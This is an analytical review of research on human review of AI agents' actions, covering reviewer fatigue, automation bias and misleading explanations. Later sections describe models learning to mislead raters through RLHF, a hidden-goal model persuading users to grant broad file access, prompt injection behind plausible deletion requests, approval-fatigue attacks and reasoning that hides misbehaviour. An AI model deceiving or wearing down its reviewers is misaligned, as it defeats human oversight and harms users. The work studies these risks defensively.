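Research on how attention fades goes back to people watching for enemy aircraft and submarines. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They detected fewer jumps after the first half hour. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or information about their own performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the decades of work that followed.

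Researchers still disagree about the cause. Observers might become worse at telling a signal from background events, or more reluctant to report one when they are unsure. They might also stop looking at times because they are daydreaming or have nodded off. Klein and Feltmate point out that this is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two, since a person who is not looking reports neither real signals nor false ones.

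The decline may be much smaller in real jobs. The breast-screening study covered 360 specialists and about 1.07 million women. The specialists' cancer detection rate did not change over up to 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% at the 200th case, so their overall accuracy improved. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies in real workplaces. One of two radar studies showed a decline. Airport screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. In Norwegian breast screening, detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%.

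In Mackworth's task the clock hand kept moving, so an observer whose mind wandered for a second missed the signal for good, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the specialist decides. Supervising an agent live is more like watching the clock, because a harmful command can run while the person is looking elsewhere. A permission prompt is more like the mammogram, since it stays open until the reviewer answers. Strict limits on session length are therefore easier to justify for people who watch agents work than for people who answer prompts. Reviewers who answer prompts probably benefit more from control over their pace and breaks, which they lose as the queue grows.

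Still, the reassuring results from mammography come from screening specialists who have years of training and do nothing else during a session. Nobody has shown that the results extend to developers who answer prompts in between writing code and reading messages.

### When almost nothing is dangerous

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have plenty of time and energy. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that established this. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

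A calculation with invented numbers shows how even an able reviewer can come to miss more dangerous actions. Suppose the reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for acceptable actions and 2 for dangerous ones. A reviewer who denies everything above 1 stops 84% of dangerous actions and 16% of acceptable ones. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, that reviewer blocks about 160 acceptable actions for every dangerous one that comes up, and will soon want to block fewer. Raising the threshold to 2 reduces that number to about 23, but the reviewer then catches only 50% of dangerous actions.

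The reviewer's ability has not changed in this example, and experiments usually find the same. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Small studies reported the biggest shifts, so the true average may be lower. Professional screeners and radiologists did not reliably differ from novices, which suggests that hiring experienced reviewers would not be enough to solve the problem.

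The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. With rare targets, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. An agent's reviewer gets similar feedback, because most allowed commands run without trouble. Mistakes take much longer to discover, since stolen data or a lost branch may go unnoticed for weeks. This lopsided feedback could make reviewers even more lenient than the experiments suggest, although nobody appears to have tested that.

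Without feedback, people sometimes drift the other way. When they sort items one at a time, they may start to include milder cases in a category as its members become rare. So a reviewer who never learns the outcome of a decision might start to deny harmless commands that look unusual. Caruso and colleagues note that this drift has seldom appeared in visual search.

Planting known targets can help people find rare ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search images for a rare letter T. They mixed in extra images that contained a known target and showed the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. Airports already do something similar when they project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. In a further experiment with two different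 targets, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real one. An organisation that planted only destructive commands among its prompts might therefore make reviewers better at noticing deletions but not stolen passwords.

Finding a letter on a screen is unlike working out what a shell command will do, so the size of these effects may not carry over. In most of the experiments, targets also appeared in 2% to 5% of images, which is probably much more often than dangerous commands appear in ordinary coding. But the reasoning about thresholds applies to any yes-or-no decision. Extra prompts can do harm even when the reviewer is fresh, because escalating another 100 routine actions makes the dangerous ones a smaller share of what the reviewer sees.

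### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, combines the effects of volume in a single formula. It gives a reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance that they stop a dangerous action put in front of them, as:

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, l − C))

Here *l* is the number of reviews the person has done, *C* is their capacity, *s* is how much reliability falls with each review beyond that, and *r_min* is the minimum reliability. With *C* = 25, *s* = 0.02 and *r_min* = 0.2, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25 prompts. Each further prompt lowers the chance of stopping one by two percentage points, to 60% at the 45th prompt and a minimum of 20% from the 65th onwards.

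Now suppose that an agent proposes 200 actions, ten of them dangerous. The table compares four ways of using this reviewer.

| What the reviewer sees | Dangerous actions shown | Average reliability | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, in random order | 10 | 38% | 3.8 |
| A well-chosen 40 | 8 | 94% | 7.5 |
| A random 40 | 2 | 94% | 1.9 |
| The well-chosen 40 first, then the other 160 | 10 | 94%, then 24% | 8.0 |

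Reviewing a well-chosen fifth of the actions stops about twice as many dangerous ones as reviewing them all, even though two of the ten dangerous actions never reach the reviewer. A set of 40 stops as many as full review if it contains four of the ten, and more if it contains five. A random selection does worse than full review, so asking less often helps only if the system can roughly identify which actions are dangerous. The rules for choosing which actions to escalate therefore matter as much as how many are escalated.

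The bottom row shows that extra reviews do no harm in this model if they come last. The harm comes from routine prompts that use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. A reviewer of finished work can check the riskiest items first, but a reviewer who approves live actions has to take them in the order the agent proposes them.

Turan, an independent researcher, applied the formula to 125 coding-agent actions. A language model or a set of fixed rules gave each one a risk score from 0 to 100, and the system escalated every action above a chosen threshold. Turan counted a missed action that should have been blocked as 50 times as costly as a needless escalation. With a reviewer who never tired, the cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything. With a reviewer who did tire, the simulation let through the least danger at a lower rate:

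| Reviewer's capacity (*C*) | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In ordinary work, where most actions are harmless, the best share to escalate would probably be far lower than 64%. Turan chose the actions to be difficult and labelled 83 of the 125, about two thirds, as needing approval or blocking.

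The bigger limitation is that Turan assumed the fatigue curve. As Turan acknowledges, if a reviewer's reliability falls far enough, a simulation is almost bound to find that escalating every action works worse than escalating a well-chosen few. The formula also starts from a reviewer who makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous actions even early in a session. If the whole curve in the worked example were scaled down to start at 17%, reviewing all 200 actions would stop 0.6 dangerous ones on average, and reviewing the well-chosen 40 would stop 1.3. Choosing well would still double the number stopped, but nearly nine in ten dangerous actions would run.

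Turan also measured how much reviewers agree about which actions are risky. The reviewers were a language model playing three roles, and each labelled the same 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe, while the "cautious" one considered only 45 safe. Some of this disagreement came from the roles themselves, which call for different attitudes to risk. The result makes it plausible that people would also disagree, but it does not measure how much. If they do, a catch rate depends partly on whose judgment defines a harmful action.

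Attackers can also exploit the volume of requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

### Has anyone measured the curve in people?

Turan calls for an experiment that fits the curve to real reviewers, but no one appears to have published one yet. Recent studies of human approval are too short for this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens, using 80 volunteers who made 12 decisions each, and the participants in Yan's study supervised 18 actions. Both studies end before the 25th review, where reliability begins to fall in the worked example.

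Anthropic's early and late catch rates come closest to measuring how reliability changes as reviewers answer more prompts. They suggest a steep decline, but two figures are too few to tell whether reliability falls gradually from the start or holds steady up to some capacity and then drops. If there is a capacity, an organisation can stay below it by limiting how many prompts each person answers, but if the decline starts with the first few prompts, every routine question makes later reviews less reliable.

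A useful experiment would place dangerous actions at random points in sessions of 100 prompts or more. It would also need to vary breaks, repetition and the share of dangerous actions separately, because the formula counts only completed reviews. The formula predicts the same fatigue from 60 prompts in an hour as from 60 spread over a week, although the warning experiments found that attention partly recovers overnight.

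## Why do reviewers defer to the system even when they have time?

A rested reviewer with an empty queue can still approve a harmful action, because the system's output affects what they check and what they believe. Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong suggestion, such as an agent's proposal to delete branches that a colleague still needs. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a developer assumes that a command is safe because it came without a warning.

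### A flight simulator with an unreliable aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the classic experiment on both errors. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction another six times.

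| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses on the 88 routine events and losing about six on the 12 where the aid failed. At those rates, the aid would reduce the number of correct responses only if it failed on more than about a fifth of events. But this calculation counts every event equally, and the harm from one deleted database can outweigh the benefit of hundreds of approved test runs.

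On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a similar result with professional pilots in a simulator. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A notice that "the agent can make mistakes" may therefore have little effect, since people can believe it and still not check.

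The joystick task needed constant attention, so the students may have made some of their errors because they were busy. More recent experiments gave people more time to think.

### Doctors and programmers with AI help

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group's top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the group given the errors was right in about 62% of the altered ones.

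The trial had no group that worked without AI, which makes the gap harder to interpret. Some of these physicians might have got the altered cases wrong on their own, in which case they lost the benefit of good advice but the bad advice didn't mislead them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, uses a stricter measure by counting how often people give up a correct first judgment after seeing a wrong suggestion.

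Errors of omission are closer to what happens when an agent hands over work that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they decided for themselves when a task was finished. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

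In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond what was required, but often in ways that could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was meant to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not show this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 cases, participants did only generic checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five others, they produced a result that exposed the defect but misread it.

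Everyone who did these tasks saw the checks pass, so the experiment does not show how many defects they missed because of that reassuring result. Lack of skill was probably another cause, since beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Participants could also test the finished code they were reviewing, whereas a reviewer usually cannot test a deletion before approving it.

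### Do experts defer less?

Rates of automation bias vary widely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, both far below the 65% in the flight simulator.

Motivation might explain some of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own jobs. This gives some reason for optimism about staff who review agents in a field they know.

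Experts also defer to wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

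### Anchoring, complacency and reasonable trust

The mammogram study shows how hard it is to tell why people defer. The system's suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists might have given too much weight to advice because it came from a computer (automation bias). They might have stayed close to the first rating they saw, whatever its source (anchoring). Or they might have stopped checking carefully because the system had been right ten times in a row (complacency).

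Experimenters can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If reviewers defer less when the same suggestion carries a colleague's name, they defer partly because it comes from a machine. If they defer less when they record their own answer before seeing the suggestion, anchoring contributes. If they defer more after a longer run of correct suggestions, they are becoming complacent.

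Permission prompts can easily cause anchoring, because the reviewer normally sees the agent's command before thinking about which command would be right. The stricter measure in *Stuck on Suggestions* would miss some of this effect, because it requires people to commit to an answer before seeing the system's suggestion.

Some evidence suggests that people become complacent with coding agents. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its checks. When one correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect, they fixed only one of 11. A single success may have made them relax, but those 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

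Deferring to a system that is usually right can also be sensible, because checking takes time. A simple test is to compare the cost of a check with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the harm, *L* the loss if the action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when:

p × d × L > c

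Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a 30-second check catches half of the harmful actions. Checking is worthwhile if a harmful action would set work back by more than 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours. A developer can reasonably approve a routine test run without looking further, but not the deletion of a colleague's unfinished project. A reviewer trusts the system too much when they skip a worthwhile check or approve an action despite having seen evidence that it is harmful.

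By this test, the pilots who shut down a healthy engine trusted the message too much, because they could have checked the other signs of fire quickly and the action was serious. Reviewers of agents will find the test harder to apply, because they rarely know *p*. An organisation can still apply it roughly by checking whether reviewers spend more time on actions where a mistake would do more harm. Reviewers who give a remote deletion the same two seconds as a test run are not adjusting their trust to the stakes.

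### Why agents make deference more likely

A user who reviews their own agent wants the task finished, and approving is the quickest way to continue. A denial can mean explaining the problem, waiting for another attempt or doing the step by hand. Even small amounts of extra work can affect the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer.

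The reviewer also has not done the work, so they have to reconstruct the reasoning of whoever wrote it, such as which files a command affects. One participant in the coding experiment understood what the output should be but not all of the code, so they accepted the code and ran the tests. Agents can produce work that their users could not have written and may be unable to judge. Practice with agents does not seem to solve this, since participants who often delegated work to AI fixed no more defects than those who seldom did.

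Sharing a task with a machine may also make people feel less responsible for it. According to Aviation Today, the flight-simulator researchers considered this explanation, along with a preference for mental shortcuts and a tendency to treat computers as authorities. When an agent has already planned the work, run the tests and reported success, its user has plenty of reasons to feel that someone has checked the work.

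### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave the operators with the tasks they can't automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that as automation improves, operators become worse at both monitoring it and taking over from it. Skills fade without practice, and people learn about a process by controlling it and seeing the results. The operators of the time could manage because they had learned to run their plants by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has happened and they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful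 automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes decisions because people cannot make them well enough, a person has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. She called this an impossible task. The argument applies directly to approving an agent's actions. The problem is less serious when the question is what the user wanted, because users know that better than the software does, and more serious when a reviewer has to judge the technical effects of a command they could not have written.

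Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on existing research rather than a new experiment. In that research, people who used AI for long periods became less vigilant, thought less critically or lost skills, and there is early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The paper also cites interviews in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

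The step from these findings to the claim about oversight is an inference. Writing essays with AI is different from reviewing an agent's actions, and the paper cites no measurements of reviewers' skill before and after months of approving permission prompts. People might even get better at reviewing if they learn how their decisions turned out. In the coding experiment, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, though they may simply have become more suspicious or more familiar with the set-up.

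Mitchell and colleagues also suggest a potential feedback loop in which poor review makes future agents harder to review. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve their work. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer less careful. Each link is plausible, but the paper does not document a case of the whole loop occurring.

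The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions within a long plan. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. The paper's remedies include planned friction, breaks and regular practice without AI.

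### When do people and AI do better together?

If reviewers often defer to wrong suggestions, a person and an AI system together might do worse than one of them alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they cover much weaker AI than today's. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

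People working with AI did better than people working alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

| Condition | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People were better than AI alone | +0.46 |
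| AI was better than people alone | −0.54 |
| Task was to create something | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Task was to choose between options | −0.27 |

People and AI together outperformed either alone mainly when the people were better at the task than the AI to begin with. In one study, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI.

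Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and extract results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could test the second result, and the researchers made only small checks of the agents' work. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

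Reviewers might also do better if they could learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most experiments had no features to help people learn this. It found tentative evidence that humans and AI did better together when participants were told how their decisions turned out. The average loss may therefore be partly because participants were new to the system and never learned when it was wrong.

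These results apply only imperfectly to escalation, because in most of the experiments a person and an AI system answered the same question, whereas in escalation an agent proposes an action and a reviewer decides whether to allow it. Still, the results suggest asking people about things they know better than the software does, such as whether they meant to include the shared server. They give less support for asking a typical user whether an unfamiliar shell command is safe.

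### Does a human reviewer legitimise a flawed system?

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. His review of 41 policies, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), found that they rely on people to do things that, according to the evidence, people mostly cannot do. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing an algorithm's risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them.

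Green argues that a rule requiring human oversight creates false confidence if the oversight does not work. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and answer critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built it. A company that sells an agent could use permission prompts the same way, by treating every click on "allow" as the user's acceptance of responsibility.

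The best reply is that this objection applies to using human review as an excuse, not to human review itself. Even a reviewer who stops only 13.6% of dangerous commands prevents some harm, and only the user can say whether they authorised a purchase or a message. Removing the reviewer would not make a flawed agent safer or ensure that its developer accepted responsibility.

The reply works only if having a reviewer does not lead anyone to weaken other safeguards, such as limits on what the agent can access. It also requires a fairer way to assign blame, since Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who approves a prompt without understanding it is less responsible for the result. Dissanayake and colleagues likewise conclude that giving users the final approval is not enough to make their responsibility meaningful.

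Green's proposal leaves room for human reviewers. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review both before the agency adopted the system. For agents, the equivalent would be measuring how often reviewers catch problems before relying on their approval. Anthropic measured this only after Claude Code had been asking users for permission for more than a year.

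## Can an agent's explanation mislead its reviewer?

Agents usually give reasons for the actions they propose, and a reviewer who is inclined to defer may accept the reasons without checking the action. In most experiments, a plausible explanation made both people and models acting as judges more willing to accept a wrong answer. Few of these experiments tested decisions about whether to allow an agent's action, so their results apply only partly to permission prompts.

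Suppose the coding agent adds a sentence to its request to delete branches on the shared server: "All 14 branches are merged, and nobody has touched them since March." The sentence could be false by mistake, for example because the agent read the dates from an outdated local copy. If training rewarded the model for convincing people, it may write reassuring sentences whether or not it has checked anything. A misaligned model, or an attacker using prompt injection, could also write the sentence to deceive the reviewer.

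The developer sees the same sentence in all three cases. How much it should reassure them depends on how often the agent would write something similar about a harmful action. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and 98% of acceptable actions come with a reassuring explanation. If the agent gives a reassuring explanation for only 49% of harmful actions and mentions a problem in the rest, an action with a reassuring explanation has about a one in 2,000 chance of being harmful, half the original rate. If the agent reassures the reviewer about 98% of harmful actions too, the chance stays at one in 1,000, and the explanation is worthless as evidence, though it may still reassure the reviewer.

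### Honest mistakes that read well

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, studied explanations that a model gave for its real predictions. They asked 320 people to judge either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was right roughly 70% of the time on these tasks. A quarter saw no explanation. The others saw one written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

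The explanations made no clear difference to how often people were right. People followed the model more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations had a weaker effect on how often people followed the model, and people took longer to decide after reading them.

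A reviewer's accuracy can stay the same while they catch fewer of an agent's harmful actions, because accuracy weights denying a safe action and approving a harmful deletion equally. However, these participants were predicting facts about strangers, whereas a developer can compare an agent's explanation with their own request.

Agents' descriptions of their own work are usually right. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions of code changes consistently matched the changes closely in meaning. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) looked for exceptions in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. A pull request proposes changes to a project and includes a written description for reviewers. An automatic score flagged 406 descriptions (1.7%) as clearly inconsistent with the code.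 In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the score found only about 55% of the clear mismatches, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

The researchers also sorted 432 partial or complete mismatches by type. In 45%, the description included changes the agent had not made. In another 22%, it left out significant changes, which is more worrying in a permission prompt because the omitted change may be the harmful one.

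People accepted 28% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the rest. Much of the gap comes from one agent, GitHub Copilot, which had only eight of its 234 flagged pull requests accepted. For the other four agents together, people accepted about 62% of flagged pull requests and 82% of the rest. Some flagged pull requests also seem to have contained little finished work, which would be reason enough to reject them, so the gap may not show that reviewers notice misleading descriptions. Reviewers could also read the code at their own pace before it became part of the project.

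### Training that rewards convincing people

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If people sometimes give high ratings to wrong answers that look right, this process rewards the model for producing answers that look right, even when they are wrong.

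Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that models can learn to mislead reviewers under ordinary training. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then had up to three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but the 35 people who judged the story answers accepted 65% of the wrong ones after one version of the training, compared with 41% before it. Among the ten students who judged the programs, the rate of accepting wrong ones rose by 18 percentage points.

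The trained models learned to make up evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tended to run. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

Later work cast doubt on much of this result. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) reports that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards did not see the story. Under those conditions, a model can still learn to give answers that sound right, with little chance of learning to answer correctly.

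The three researchers then repeated one of the original study's three training set-ups with a newer model and the full stories. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared. It also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened stories, although that model learned almost nothing useful. They did not repeat the tests with people.

Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since human raters cannot check everything either. Their critics accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, but they dispute how strong the effect is in standard training. The 2024 figures are therefore poor estimates of how much today's models mislead people.

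The dispute suggests that the risk is greatest when whoever gives the reward can't check the facts, because training is then more likely to favour persuasion over accuracy. The feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues suggest, in which agents learn from the approvals of tired reviewers, would have this weakness. Neither study tested this, because both looked at answers and programs rather than requests for permission to act.

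### Deliberate deception

Experiments on deception show how much deliberately misleading explanations can change people's beliefs. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, had 589 people each rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and the participant could revise the rating. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the label alone or the label with a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

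| | Effect of a wrong label alone | Further effect of adding an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | +0.71 points | +0.32 points |
| Belief in true headlines | −1.72 points | −0.72 points |

The label caused most of the harm, and adding the explanation increased the label's effect by more than 40%. Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did. That may be partly because an honest explanation often confirms what the reader already thinks, which leaves less room for change.

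Some readers noticed bad reasoning, since belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when a deceptive explanation did not logically support its label than when it did. For true headlines, faulty logic made no clear difference. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline that came with one.

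The most convincing style seems to be that of a sober expert. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people explanations of right and wrong answers, varying the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. People reported almost as much trust in the wrong answers as in the right ones. Trust in wrong answers held up best when the explanation combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone and reasoning typical of the field. People were easier to mislead on harder questions, and in medicine and business than in mathematics and law. Together with the weak effect of extreme persuasion in the prediction experiment, this suggests that reviewers who watch for a sales pitch will miss the explanations most likely to mislead them.

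Fan and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot change a model's answer but can rewrite the explanation before the user sees it, for instance through a compromised plug-in. The same attack could work on a permission prompt, which would show the correct command with a false explanation beneath it.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions that resemble approving an agent's action more closely than headlines or quiz-like questions do. Its 120 participants each discussed four decisions with an AI system, which had a hidden goal in two of them. In one scenario, a coding agent helping to build a website tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory. Across all four scenarios, people chose the option that matched the model's goal 65.4% of the time. Some of them would presumably have made the same choice anyway, so persuasion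 does not account for the whole figure.

Other participants also received private warnings from a second, weaker model that followed the conversation. The warnings reduced the hidden-goal model's success rate to 30.4% overall, and by 39 percentage points in the file-access scenario. They also made people less likely to go along with honest assistants, by 8.6 points. But when an honest agent asked for access to a folder, people who had received warnings usually offered something narrower, such as uploading particular files, which is often better than either allowing or denying the original request.

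Only about 30 people faced each scenario under each condition, and the model deceived them because the researchers had told it to. The experiment shows that a model can persuade users to grant access they should refuse, but not how often agents try this without such instructions.

### The stated reason and the real cause

An agent's explanation can contain only true statements and still not describe what led to the action. A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by producing text that fits what came before. An explanation written after a tool call cannot have caused the call, and nothing guarantees that it matches the process that did.

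Reasoning that the model writes before the call is different because the model then reads it, which can influence what it does next, but this reasoning may omit other influences. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) cites several studies in which models' written reasoning was an after-the-fact justification, and notes that models may learn to keep misbehaviour out of it. Visible reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide as newer models solve more hard problems without writing out the steps.

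In the branches example, the agent might propose the deletion because a file in the repository contained an attacker's instruction, and then write that the branches look old. That may be true, and the developer could confirm every date without learning about the attack.

A misleading explanation of why an agent proposed a harmful command is often less serious for a single approval, because denying the command works whatever the agent's motive. The real cause matters more when the developer decides what to do next. An agent following an attacker's instructions will probably propose something else harmful, so the developer should stop the session rather than just deny one command.

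### Models that judge other models

An explanation can also mislead a model that reviews in place of a person. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. Each judge saw the image, the question and a proposed answer with an explanation. The researchers changed only the explanation.

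| Explanation shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Argument using a persuasion technique | 29.9% | 12.6% |

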